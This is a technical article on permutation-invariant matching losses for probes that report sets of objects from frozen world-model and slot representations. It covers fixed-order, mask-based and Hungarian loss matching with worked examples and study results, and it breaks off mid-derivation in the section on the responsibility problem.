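# Permutation-invariant matching losses for training probes that output sets of objects

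## Probes that report several objects, and why their order is a problem

A probe is a small model trained to read facts out of the internal state of another, usually larger, model. Often the fact is a single quantity, such as the angle of a block on a table. When the fact is which objects are in a scene and where they are, the answer is a set, which has no order. Training a probe requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and computing the loss for a set requires a rule for which part of the answer to compare with which object. A permutation-invariant matching loss includes such a rule, and its value does not depend on the order in which the objects or the answers are listed. The rule affects what the probe learns, and therefore the accuracy that researchers report for the larger model.

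### World models and their latent states

Many of the models that researchers now probe for objects are learned world models, which are neural networks that predict how an environment will change and how the change depends on an agent's actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the parts that most of them share. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a much shorter list of numbers called the latent state. A dynamics model takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. One image may not show everything (a ball may be behind a box), so in many environments the latent state also has to summarise what came before.

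*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trains an encoder that turns each video frame into a vector of 192 numbers, and a predictor that estimates the next frame's vector from recent vectors and actions. Training reduces the gap between the predicted vector and the one the encoder produces. A second term in the loss keeps the vectors spread out, because prediction would be trivial if the encoder mapped every image to the same vector. One of the test environments is Push-T, in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block around a plane. Nothing in the training identifies the block or gives its coordinates, so researchers usually use a probe to check whether the 192 numbers contain its position.

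### What a probe's accuracy shows

Researchers first freeze the world model's parameters. They run the model on scenes whose true contents they know, typically from a simulator, and pair each latent state with the true answer. Then they fit the probe to these pairs and score it on scenes not used to fit it. The simplest probe is linear. It computes Wh + b from a state h, and training adjusts only W and b. A slightly larger probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or more hidden layers. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which two-layer MLPs predict the 3D positions of a robot's gripper and a cube from frozen states. Researchers freeze the world model because training it along with the probe might add the cube's position to the state, and the score would then not show what the model had learned beforehand.

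Probing is about a decade old. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites the work of Alain and Bengio as an early, influential example. In 2017 they trained linear classifiers, which they called probes, on the intermediate layers of neural networks. By the time Belinkov reviewed the method for language models in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), its users had also found many limitations.

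High accuracy shows that a probe of that size can decode the fact from the state. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the fact may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. When Maes and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the block's angle in Push-T, the correlation between predicted and true angle was 0.902 for their own model and 0.745 for an older one called PLDM. With an MLP probe, the correlations were 0.990 and 0.972. PLDM's state therefore held most of the information about the angle, but in a form that the linear probe could not fully decode.

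A large probe brings the opposite risk, that it works out the answer from incidental patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends a common safeguard called the control task, which involves training the same probe on random labels and checking how far its accuracy on the real labels exceeds its accuracy on the random ones. The review also stresses that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from it. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared probe scores with planning success across four variants of LeWorldModel on Push-T. The scores differed by at most 0.03 in R², the share of variation that a probe explains, while planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

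Probe scores are still useful for comparing models. In *Σ-LeWM* (2026), one change to a world model's training raised the linear probe's score for the gripper from 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered the score for a block's position on the table from 0.93 to 0.65. This suggests that the model now keeps more information about the robot and less about the block, or keeps the block information in a form that is harder to read. That interpretation requires the probe, the data and the loss to be the same in both cases. The choice of loss is routine for one gripper and one block, but not when the probe has to report several objects.

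### Slots, mixed states and two shapes of probe

How a probe can report several objects depends on how the state stores them. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compares world models with three formats of state. LeWorldModel stores the whole scene in a single vector. DINO-WM keeps a grid of tokens, one vector for each small square of the image, so a large object covers many tokens and one token can show parts of two objects. The paper's own model uses slots, a small number of vectors each meant to hold one object. Neither the single vector nor the grid has a separate place for each object, so both of these mixed states pose the same difficulty for a probe.

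A slot does not always hold exactly one object. In Push-T, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that one slot encoder gave the agent, the block and the goal a slot each, while another, VideoSAUR, split objects across slots and blended them with the background. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) likewise warns that slots are not guaranteed to correspond to physical objects. The slots produced by Slot Attention, the best-known slot method, are also exchangeable, so a slot's number has no particular meaning.

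In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) trained probes on slots and on single mixed vectors from frozen models. Their two designs cover most of what researchers use.

A probe on slots applies one small head (the part of a network that produces an answer) to each slot separately, using the same weights. If the state has K slots, the probe emits K outputs, each describing one object's position, colour, shape and so on. Output k depends only on slot k, so reordering the slots reorders the outputs and changes nothing else. *QASA* (2026) uses the same design on photographs.

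A mixed vector isn't divided into K parts that a head could process separately, so Dittadi and colleagues give the whole vector to one head. They cut the list of numbers it produces into K equal pieces, each of which is one output. If an object has five properties and K is 10, the head produces 50 numbers. The same design would work for a token grid once the tokens have been pooled or concatenated.

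A head that receives one slot at a time can succeed only if that slot already holds an object's properties together. When the head receives a mixed vector instead, it also has to separate the objects, so some of its accuracy may reflect how well the head does this. Dittadi and colleagues varied the size of the head in both designs, from a linear map to an MLP with three hidden layers, to show how much the score depends on it.

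Neither design determines which object each output describes. The shared head returns its outputs in the arbitrary order of the slots. The head that reads everything has fixed positions, since separate weights produce output 1 and output 2, but nothing specifies which object belongs in position 1.

### Why ordinary squared error fails

Computers have to store a set in some order. The doctoral thesis *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2019) points out that a set of n objects therefore has n! equally good stored versions, which is 2 for two objects and 3,628,800 for ten. A loss that compares each output with the stored object in the same position will treat these versions as different answers.

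If a scene has two objects on a line, A at 0.40 and B at 0.70, a probe that locates both exactly might output 0.40 and 0.70, in that order. The squared error is zero if the data file lists A first. If the file lists B first, the same output for the same scene has an error of (0.40 − 0.70)² + (0.70 − 0.40)² = 0.18.

The unfair score also harms training, because the probe is trained to minimise the same loss. Suppose the file lists A first in half of all such scenes and B first in the other half, with nothing in the state to indicate which. A probe that reports both positions perfectly then has an average error of 0.09, while one that puts both outputs at 0.55, midway between the objects, has an error of 0.045 every time. Training on squared error in stored order will therefore move the outputs towards the midpoint, where there is no object. Anyone who looked only at the resulting accuracy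 could easily conclude that the frozen state holds no positions.

What the loss needs is permutation invariance. Write the K outputs as the columns of a matrix Ŷ and the scene's M objects as the columns of a matrix Y. Multiplying a matrix on the right by a permutation matrix reorders its columns. A loss L is permutation-invariant if

$$L(\hat{Y}P,\; YQ) = L(\hat{Y},\, Y) \quad \text{for all permutation matrices } P \text{ and } Q.$$

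Zhang defines permutation invariance for functions of one set and says a set loss should be invariant in both arguments, because the order of the outputs is as arbitrary as the order of the objects.

Invariance alone does not make a loss useful. A loss that compared the average of the outputs with the average of the objects would satisfy the formula, but it would give a perfect score to outputs of 0.10 and 1.00 in the scene above, because they too average 0.55. A useful loss must also compare individual outputs with individual objects, so we still have to decide which output to pair with which object.

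For an imperfect probe the answer is less obvious than one might expect. Keep A at 0.40 and B at 0.70, and let the probe emit p1 = 0.50 and p2 = 0.10. There are two ways to pair them off:

| Pairing | Error of p1 | Error of p2 | Total absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 with A, p2 with B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| p1 with B, p2 with A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Output p1 is closer to A than to B, but matching p1 with B gives a smaller total because p2 is far from B. A loss based on the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total would therefore use this pairing, whose total is 0.50. Training then pushes p1 up towards 0.70, whereas matching p1 with A would push it down towards 0.40. The frozen state and the probe's outputs are the same in both cases, and only the rule for comparing them differs.

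### When names make matching unnecessary

Most of the world-model probes described so far avoid this problem because each one predicts a fixed, named object, such as the gripper or the only block. In *H-JEPA* (October 2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues use such probes to find out what each level of their world model retains. The model has up to four levels, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. The researchers froze the model and trained a separate two-layer MLP with squared error for every named entity at every level. In Push-T, the entities are the agent's position and velocity and the block's position and orientation. In a maze environment, they are the position of a four-legged robot and the 27 numbers that describe its joints. The paper reports the squared error divided by the entity's variance, so a value near 0 means accurate recovery and a value near 1 is no better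 than always guessing the average.

One of their environments has four rooms and two moving dots, an agent and a distractor, each described by two coordinates. It requires no matching because the agent is red and the distractor is blue, so a probe for the distractor's position has a definite target in every frame. That probe's error rises at the higher levels, while the agent's position stays easy to recover. This fits Zhang, Terver and colleagues' explanation that the distractor sometimes teleports at random, and a level that predicts far ahead benefits little from keeping information it can't predict. If both dots had been red and moved alike, a single frame would not have shown which was the distractor, and the same probes would have had the two-orders problem.

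Names can also be artificial. *OA-WAM* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller that gives each object an address at the start of an episode. The address combines a description of the object, its initial appearance and a new code drawn for that episode, so even two identical mugs get different addresses. The controller forecasts each object's next state under its address, and training compares the forecast with what the cameras later show of that object. The forecaster is a trained part of the controller, not a probe on frozen state, but the same principle applies to probes. If every object has a lasting name, the loss doesn't need to match forecasts to objects. However, a separate vision system must segment the objects and track them from frame to frame. If it confuses the two mugs, the loss will compare one mug's forecast with the other's observed state, and nothing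 will signal the error.

Ordinary photographs usually provide no basis for numbering the objects in them. One street scene may show five people and the next two, with nothing to determine which person should be "person 1" in each. QASA's probe, which predicts the category and centre of each object in photographs from the COCO collection, therefore has to match its outputs to objects. The set-prediction probe in *When Slots Compete* (2026) has to do the same, predicting the same two properties for photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. Both use the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total mismatch between outputs and objects.

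## Where the pairing comes from: a fixed order, image regions or the probe's own error

To decide which output belongs with which object during training, researchers have used a sorting rule for the objects (fixed-order matching), the overlap of image regions (mask matching), and the size of the probe's own errors (loss matching). Dittadi and colleagues tried all three on frozen models. They took loss matching from the 2020 paper that introduced Slot Attention, and the other two from a 2019 paper by Greff and colleagues.

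The choice of pairing rule matters most while the probe is still inaccurate. In the earlier scene, A is at 0.40 and B is at 0.70. If slot 1 holds A and slot 2 holds B, a probe early in training might output 0.60 from slot 1 and 0.45 from slot 2. A rule based on image regions pairs slot 1 with A, because slot 1 covers the part of the image where A is, and the total squared error is 0.1025. A rule based on the probe's error chooses the opposite pairing, because its total squared error is 0.0125, and so for that step it trains the probe to read B's position from the slot that holds A.

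### Sorting the objects

Fixed-order matching needs only the objects' labels. The researcher ranks the properties, for example colour, then shape, then position. The program then sorts the objects in each scene by colour, breaks ties by shape, and breaks any remaining ties by position. Output k is always matched with the k-th object in the sorted list. The probe's outputs don't affect the assignment, and the program doesn't need to compute a cost matrix.

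Fixed-order matching requires a head that reads the whole state at once. An object's place in the list depends on the other objects, and a head that receives one slot at a time may have no information about them. If the program sorts by position, a ball at 0.40 comes first when its neighbour is at 0.70 and second when its neighbour is at 0.20, although the ball's own slot may be the same in both scenes. Dittadi and colleagues used fixed-order matching only for single mixed vectors.

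Even there, sorting makes the probe's task harder. Suppose a state holds the position r of a red ball and the position b of a blue ball, and a linear probe can read both exactly. If the program sorts by position, output 1 must be min(r, b) and output 2 must be max(r, b). No linear function of r and b equals their minimum, so the probe will make errors on a state it could have read perfectly. Sorting by colour would avoid this here, but only because every scene contains one red ball and one blue ball.

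An MLP can learn to compute a minimum, but the outputs it has to produce still jump suddenly. When the red and blue balls are almost equally far left, a tiny movement swaps their places in the list, and output 1 has to change from "red" to "blue" at once. Removing an object has a similar effect, since every object after it moves up one place. The order also reveals information about position, because an output that is always assigned the leftmost object can predict "left" without using the state.

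### Comparing image regions

Mask matching works only for slots that have an image region. Many slot models produce a mask for each slot, which is a weight for every pixel showing how much of it the slot accounts for. The researcher also needs a true mask for every object, from a simulator or hand-drawn outlines.

Dittadi and colleagues measured the overlap between an object's mask and a slot's mask by cosine similarity, which multiplies the two masks pixel by pixel, sums the results, and divides by the product of the masks' lengths as vectors. If an object covers 100 pixels, and a slot's mask covers 80 of those and 20 others, the similarity is 80 / (10 × 10) = 0.8. They then paired objects with slots using the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. If a scene has fewer objects than slots, some slots are left unpaired.

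*SlotAVS* (2026), which segments the sources of sound in video, combines two other measures of overlap for the same purpose. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two masks share by the area they cover together, which gives 80/120, or 0.67, for the masks above. The Dice score divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 0.80. *SlotAVS* uses the pairing to guide the training of the slots' own masks rather than a probe on a frozen state.

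Frozen slots allow all the assignments to be computed before probe training begins. The assignments are the same for a linear probe and a large MLP, and they don't change during training. If the masks are accurate, the probe is never trained on the wrong object's labels.

### Using the probe's own error

Loss matching uses only the labels that the probe already has to predict, and it works for both slots and mixed vectors. Entry (k, m) of the cost matrix is the loss from comparing output k with object m. Dittadi and colleagues summed squared error for numerical properties and cross-entropy for categories. Cross-entropy grows as the probe gives the correct category less probability. The one-to-one assignment with the lowest total loss then determines which object each output is trained to predict, and this assignment can change whenever the outputs change.

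In the two-slot example loss matching chose the wrong pairing. Whether it recovers depends on the order of the outputs. Let o₁ and o₂ be the outputs from the slots that hold A and B, whose true positions are a and b. The cost of the correct pairing minus the cost of the swapped one is

$$\left[(o_1-a)^2+(o_2-b)^2\right]-\left[(o_1-b)^2+(o_2-a)^2\right] = -2\,(o_1-o_2)(a-b).$$

The correct pairing has the lower matching loss whenever the outputs lie in the same order along the line as their objects. The probe can therefore be quite inaccurate and still receive the right targets, as long as it places the left-hand object to the left of the other.

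With two objects, an untrained head that gives almost the same output for every slot will get the pairing right roughly half the time, so its average target is about midway between the slot's own object and the other one. This midpoint still moves when the slot's own object moves, so the head can begin to learn the connection between the slot and its object. Once it has learned even a weak connection, the pairing starts to be right more often. The argument is less tidy with many objects and properties, and it assumes that each slot holds one object's properties, which is not always true.

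### The comparison on 250 frozen models

Most measurements of matching losses from 2019 to 2022 come from networks trained end to end, where the loss also changes the representation. Dittadi and colleagues kept the representations frozen. They trained four slot models (MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE) on five collections of synthetic images with ten random seeds each, for a total of 200 models. On the same collections, they trained 50 variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress a whole image into one vector and reconstruct the image from it. These were of two kinds, with five seeds each per collection. All the models learned from still images, and none predicts how a scene will change, so the results may not carry over fully to world models.

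One of the collections, Objects Room, has masks but no property labels, which left four for the probes:

| Collection | Objects per scene | Slots | Properties to predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR6 | 3–6 | 7 | colour, material, shape, size, two coordinates |
| Multi-dSprites | 2–5 | 6 | colour, scale, shape, two coordinates |
| Shapestacks | 2–6 | 7 | shape, colour |
| Tetrominoes | 3 | 4 | shape (19 kinds), colour, two coordinates |

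SPACE, which works differently, had 69 slots (21 on Tetrominoes). The VAE's vector had 64 numbers for each slot in the slot models other than SPACE, or 448 on CLEVR6. The MLP probes had hidden layers of 256 units. Each probe learned from 10,000 images, with 1,000 more to decide when to stop training and 2,000 for testing.

The researchers trained the slot probes with loss matching and with mask matching, and the VAE probes with loss matching and with fixed-order matching. Loss matching is the only rule they used for both, and the paper's main results use it. Under that rule, the probes predicted most properties accurately from slots. They usually scored lower on VAE vectors, though not always by much, and predicted colour and size in CLEVR6 fairly well from both.

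A larger probe often made little difference, but it helped in predicting shape in Tetrominoes and colour in Shapestacks from VAE vectors. A linear probe did no better than a constant guess on these two tasks, while probes with one or two hidden layers were fairly accurate. With Slot Attention's slots, a linear probe got a perfect score for Tetrominoes shapes.

For slots, the paper's conclusions held under both rules, including the finding that models which separate objects well also give better probe scores. The researchers measured separation by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares a model's grouping of pixels with the true grouping and is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The correlation between ARI and probe score tended to be stronger with mask matching. Dittadi and colleagues found this unsurprising, presumably because bad masks lower the ARI and make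 the pairing less accurate.

For VAE vectors, loss matching was significantly better than fixed-order matching in a few cases. The paper suggests that the matching algorithm may find an object reasonably close to most of the probe's outputs even if they ignore the image, as long as they differ from one another. This could raise the score regardless of what the vectors contain, so a higher score under loss matching is weak evidence that the state is easier to read.

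The appendix covers every combination of matching rule, probe size and type of altered image, but its plots do not show the same slots' scores under two rules side by side. The study therefore shows that its main conclusions about slots do not depend on the matching rule, but it does not report how much an individual score changes between rules.

### Objects with properties the probe has never seen

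Loss matching is difficult when an object has a property that was absent from the training data. Dittadi and colleagues added triangles to Multi-dSprites scenes, although the probes had been trained only on ellipses, squares and hearts. These probes cannot output "triangle", so the shape part of the loss is meaningless for a triangle, and including it could distort the pairing of the whole scene.

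They dealt with this by matching twice. The program first pairs outputs with all the objects, using only the properties that remain valid for every object. In the triangle scenes, these are colour, scale and position. It keeps only the triangle's pair, then matches the remaining outputs with the remaining objects using all the properties, including shape. This gives the triangle a reasonably fair partner while still using the full loss to match the familiar objects.

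Mask matching needs no such fix, because a triangle's region overlaps with a slot's region just as a square's does. For fixed-order matching, the researchers changed the sorting rule to move the unfamiliar object towards the end of the list, which kept the familiar objects in their usual order. A probe trained on such altered scenes was still at a disadvantage, because it had learned to predict only the familiar objects and at test time had to predict, on average, one more object than in training.

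With these adjustments, they found that changing one object's colour, texture or shape often made the probe much worse on that object but hardly affected its predictions for the others. Retraining the probe on altered scenes did not help much, which suggests that the change had damaged the slot itself as well as confusing the probe. That result also held under mask matching, which is useful to know because the two-step procedure is complicated enough that it could have produced the result itself.

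### When a slot holds pieces of several objects

Mask matching depends on masks that follow objects, and some models don't produce them. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, repainted the objects of CLEVR and Multi-dSprites in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They then trained MONet and Slot Attention on the new images. MONet tended to group pixels by colour, splitting objects across several slots and combining fragments of different objects in one slot. Papa and colleagues call this hyper-segmentation. Slot Attention sometimes split an object between slots but did not mix distant objects in one slot.

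A small example shows why mask matching fails under hyper-segmentation. Suppose two objects each cover 100 pixels, half yellow and half blue. One slot takes all the yellow pixels and another all the blue ones. Each slot then shares 50 pixels with each object, so all four cosine similarities are 50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5. The two possible pairings have the same total similarity, so the program chooses between them based on tiny irregularities in the masks. From one scene to the next, the probe gets its target from one object or the other more or less at random.

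Papa and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. Loss matching assumes that an untrained probe's pairing errors will eventually disappear. Mask matching avoids those errors but relies on the model's masks being close to the true ones. They tested both rules on the same frozen models, with a linear probe and a one-layer MLP, and used only properties that the repainting had left intact. Loss matching gave significantly higher scores than mask matching for MONet, especially for numerical properties, while the two rules gave similar scores for Slot Attention.

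This is the most direct evidence that the source of the pairing alone can change a probe's score. But MONet's higher score doesn't necessarily describe its slots more accurately. Mask matching may underrate the slots because it trains the probe on erratic targets, while loss matching may overrate them because it pairs each object with a slot whose output happens to fit. MONet scored below Slot Attention even with loss matching, so the ranking of the two models doesn't depend on MONet's poor masks. For a new model, a wide gap between the two scores would be a good reason to inspect the masks before trusting either score.

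### Two probes on the same photographs

*When Slots Compete* is a more recent example that uses photographs instead of synthetic scenes. It proposes merging slots whose attention maps (which show how strongly each slot draws on each part of the image) overlap too much, so that an object split between two slots ends up in one. The paper tests this on DINOSAUR, a slot model that learns by reconstructing the features of a pretrained image network. The researchers trained two probes on the frozen slots of each version of the model, with and without merging.

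The set-prediction probe uses loss matching, with a cost matrix that combines the error in category with the squared distance between centres. The object-recognition probe outputs a category and a bounding box, and its pairing comes from image regions. The program assigns each pixel to the slot that attends to it most, compares the resulting regions with the true objects by IoU, and finds the best one-to-one assignment. It discards pairs with an IoU below 0.1.

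| Probe | Source of the pairing | Category accuracy, original slots | Category accuracy, with merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set prediction | Probe's own error | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| Object recognition | Image regions | 80.5% | 83.0% |

Merging adds similar gains under the two protocols, 2.7 and 2.5 points, but the same original slots score about six points higher with the region-based probe. That gap can't be attributed to the pairing rule alone, because the probes also differ in what else they must predict, and the 0.1 threshold removes objects that no slot covers properly, which are likely to be the hard ones. A probe's category accuracy on these photographs could therefore reasonably be reported as 74% or 80%, and neither figure means much without the protocol. Because a discard rule can raise accuracy by dropping difficult objects, the share of objects that were matched also matters,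 and the object-recognition protocol measures it.

The two category figures don't measure whether the slots record where objects are. The set-prediction probe explained only about a quarter of the variation in the objects' centres, with an R² of 0.245 horizontally and 0.239 vertically. Merging raised these to 0.266 and 0.258.

### Several objects in one slot

Loss matching and mask matching, as described so far, both assign at most one object to each slot. In *Neural Slot Interpreters*, Dedhia and Jha (2024) object that this limits what a slot can be said to represent. In one of their photographs, a single slot covers several bowls and a spoon. A one-to-one rule would pair one of these objects with that slot and the others with slots that hold something else, or with no slot.

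Their alternative, the Neural Slot Interpreter (NSI), lets each object choose a slot. One network turns each object's list of properties into a vector zₙ, and another turns each slot into a vector sₖ in the same space. Every object goes to the slot with which its vector has the largest dot product, and several objects may choose the same slot. The sum of these products measures how well an image fits a list of N objects:

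$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{k}\; s_k \cdot z_n .$$

Training on batches of images and their object lists pushes the score of each image with its own list above the scores of mismatched pairs. This objective doesn't compare predicted positions or colours with true ones, so it replaces the matching loss entirely.

Dedhia and Jha compared three ways of training DINOSAUR's slots. In one the slots only had to reconstruct image features, in another they also had to predict object properties under one-to-one matching, and the last used NSI. They measured ARI on the pixels that belong to objects, multiplied by 100:

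| Images | Reconstruction only | One-to-one matching | NSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVRTex (synthetic) | 87.79 | 88.37 | 89.89 |
| MOVi-C (synthetic) | 65.53 | 65.61 | 66.41 |
| COCO (photographs) | 40.12 | 32.18 | 44.24 |

One-to-one matching did not hurt results on the synthetic scenes but lowered them by eight points on photographs. The paper's explanation is that forcing every slot to specialise in a single object is too hard in crowded real scenes, so the slots deteriorate.

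The experiment is limited evidence about probes because the matching loss changed the slots themselves, which can't happen when a probe reads a frozen state. The comparison with NSI is also uneven, because the listed COCO settings give NSI 15 slots during training and the other two methods 93. The longest object list in COCO also has 93 entries, so the one-object rule is probably the reason for the larger number. The number of slots may explain part of NSI's lead, but not the drop from 40.12 to 32.18, which is between the two methods that used the same settings.

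The one-object rule causes a different problem when slots are frozen. If a slot holds a chair and a table, a probe that emits one output per slot can report only one of them, so it will score low even if the slot describes both perfectly. One remedy is to emit several outputs per slot, as Dedhia and Jha's detector does, with up to five objects per slot on MOVi-C and eight on COCO. They report that it beat earlier one-object-per-slot detectors by 20–30% when the test accepted loosely placed boxes, and that its lead over a fine-tuned DINOSAUR grew when scenes had up to 30 objects instead of 10. Some of the gain may come from the NSI-trained slots rather than the extra outputs.

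The ordering problem also applies to the detector. Once NSI has assigned three bowls to a slot, nothing determines which of the slot's outputs should describe which bowl. Dedhia and Jha pair them using one-to-one loss matching within each slot.

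## One-to-one matching: the Hungarian loss step by step

Most of the set-valued probes described so far use one-to-one loss matching, and the total error of the cheapest pairing also serves as their training loss. For K outputs and equally many objects,

$$L_H(\hat{Y}, Y) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} c\big(\hat{y}_k,\, y_{\pi(k)}\big),$$

where c is the error between one output and one object, and π ranges over every way of giving each output a different object. The name "Hungarian loss" comes from the Hungarian algorithm, which H. W. Kuhn published in 1955 and which finds this minimum without trying every pairing.

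### One training step

For the earlier scene in which the probe emits p1 = 0.50 and p2 = 0.10, the program first fills in the cost matrix, here with absolute errors:

| | A (0.40) | B (0.70) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p1 (0.50) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| p2 (0.10) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A greedy program would pair the output and object with the smallest entry, then repeat with those that remain. Here it would pair p1 with A first and end up with a total of 0.70 instead of the best possible 0.50.

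The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total by subtracting constants from rows and columns. Every complete pairing includes exactly one entry from each row and one from each column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row or column lowers every pairing's total by the same amount and doesn't change which is lowest. Subtracting 0.10 from the first row and 0.30 from the second leaves (0, 0.10) and (0, 0.30). Subtracting 0.10 from the second column then leaves (0, 0) and (0, 0.20). Pairing p1 with B and p2 with A now gives a total of zero, and since no entry is negative, no other pairing can have a lower total. The amounts subtracted add up to 0.50, the pairing's original total. In larger matrices, the first subtractions often don't produce a complete pairing made of zeros, and the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until there is one.

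The program then holds this pairing fixed and computes gradients, which show how the loss would respond to small changes in the outputs. Probes usually train on squared error, which gives the same pairing here (0.13 against 0.37). The gradient for each output is twice its distance from its assigned object, with a sign, and training moves the output the opposite way:

| Output | Best pairing: target | Gradient | Greedy pairing: target | Gradient |
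| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 = 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.40 (moves up) | 0.40 | +0.20 (moves down) |
| p2 = 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.60 (moves up) | 0.70 | −1.20 (moves up) |

If the outputs could move freely, a step of 0.1 times the gradient would move them to 0.54 and 0.16 under the best pairing, and to 0.48 and 0.22 under the greedy one. In practice, the step changes the probe's weights. In a linear probe, the gradient for the weights behind output k is 2(pₖ − y) h, where h is the state and y is the object assigned to that output. Under the best pairing, object A does not contribute to the gradient for the weights behind p1, although it is closer to p1 than the other object is.

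The choice of pairing has no gradient, but treating it as fixed still gives the correct gradient when one pairing has a strictly lower total loss than every other. A small enough change in the outputs then leaves the same pairing lowest, so the gradient of the minimum is the gradient of that pairing's total loss. Where two pairings tie for lowest, the minimum is continuous but its gradient jumps.

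This reasoning holds only if the program chooses the pairing by the same quantity it trains on, and not every program does. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, an influential object detector trained with a Hungarian loss. DETR chooses pairs using the probability of the correct category, but trains on the logarithm of that probability. With such a mismatch, the training loss can jump when the pairing changes. According to *Hausdorff Distance Matching with Adaptive Query Denoising for Rotated Detection Transformer* (2023), detectors of this family commonly align the quantity used for pairing with the one used for training.

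### Running time and unequal numbers

The Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of items, so doubling the number of items makes it take about eight times as long. For ten items, the cube is 1,000, while there are more than 3.6 million possible one-to-one matchings. Zhang adds that the algorithm is hard to run in parallel, which is a disadvantage on the graphics processors used to train neural networks.

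Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Deep Set Prediction Networks*, found the Hungarian loss too slow for handwritten digits stored as sets of up to 342 points, where the cube of the set size is about 40 million. They used the Chamfer loss for the digits and kept the Hungarian loss for scenes of at most ten objects. Most object probes deal with scenes of that size, so running time is rarely a reason to avoid one-to-one matching.

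A probe has a fixed number of outputs K, but the number of objects varies between scenes, so the cost matrix is usually rectangular. Suppose the probe above also emits p3 = 0.65, which is 0.25 from A and 0.05 from B. The matching with the smallest total distance now pairs p1 with A and p3 with B, for a total of 0.15. Output p2 is unmatched, so its position gets no gradient in this step. Adding p3 also changes p1's target from B to A.

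*ASPIRE* (2026) uses rectangular matching to predict saddle points, arrangements of atoms that a material passes through between stable states. Its first round matches every target to a distinct output when there are enough outputs, and later rounds match the remaining outputs to targets. Probes more often pad the list of objects with "nothing here" entries so that every output has a target. If there are more objects than outputs, some objects go unmatched, and the probe can't output them even if the state encodes them.

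### How the cost weights decide who goes with whom

When objects have several properties, each entry of the cost matrix adds up errors of different kinds, and the researcher has to weight them. Suppose A is red and B is blue. Output 1 is at 0.45 and gives blue a probability of 0.9 and red 0.1. Output 2 is at 0.65 and gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1. The probe has located two objects well and identified two colours correctly, but has combined them the wrong way round. Let the cost be the absolute position error plus a weight w times one minus the probability of the true colour:

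| Pairing | Position error | Colour error | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 with A, output 2 with B | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 0.28 |
| Output 1 with B, output 2 with A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

When w is above 0.25, outputs are paired with objects by colour, so training keeps the colours and moves both positions. When w is below 0.25, they are paired by position, so training keeps the positions and reverses the colours. If the researcher scores the probe with the same pairing, these outputs have perfect colour accuracy and an average position error of 0.25 in the first case, and zero colour accuracy and an error of 0.05 in the second. A reported colour accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the weights.

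The choice of units also affects how much position counts. Measuring the same positions in hundredths would make the position errors 10 and 50, and position would decide the pairing even at w = 1. Squaring makes position count less when the errors are below 1. The set-prediction probe in *When Slots Compete* uses squared distances between centres, with coordinates that run from 0 to 1. A centre that is off by 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the matching cost, so category will decide most pairings unless position has a large weight.

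Carion and colleagues chose probabilities for matching partly to keep the terms on comparable scales. One minus a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the negative logarithm is 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and 6.9 at 0.001. With the logarithm, a confident mistake about a category could therefore outweigh any position error. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) writes DETR's full matching cost as a weighted sum of three terms: category, the difference in box coordinates, and a measure of box overlap that doesn't depend on the box's size.

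Carion and colleagues also removed the two box terms one at a time. DETR's average precision, a standard detection score, was 40.6 with both terms, 39.9 without the coordinate term and 35.8 without the overlap term. Each removal changed both the matching cost and the training loss, so we can't tell how much of each drop came from worse pairing. DETR is also trained end to end, so a probe on a frozen state could respond differently.

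### The responsibility problem

The Hungarian loss ignores the order of the outputs, but a head that reads a mixed vector still has numbered outputs. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019) showed in *FSPool* that this causes a problem that changing the matching loss does not fix. They called it the responsibility problem because each numbered output has to be responsible for one of the objects.

Suppose a rod with identical balls at its two ends turns about its centre. At the start, output 1 gives the position of the left ball and output 2 that of the right ball. After half a turn, the balls have swapped places, so the set of positions and the image are the same as at the start. A state computed from that image alone is also the same, so the probe has to emit the same numbers as before, with output 1 on the left. But if output 1 had followed its ball smoothly, it would now be on the right.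 To be correct throughout the turn, the outputs must exchange balls at some angle, each jumping the length of the rod.

Linear maps and ordinary MLPs are continuous functions, so they cannot jump. If the state also changes smoothly as the rod turns, the probe must be wrong at some angle, and a short calculation shows by how much. Put the centre of the rod at the origin and let its half-length be 1, so that the balls are at u and −u. For outputs y₁ and y₂, the total squared errors of the two possible pairings are

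$$\lVert y_1\rVert^2 + \lVert y_2\rVert^2 + 2 \;\mp\; 2\,(y_1 - y_2)\cdot u .$$

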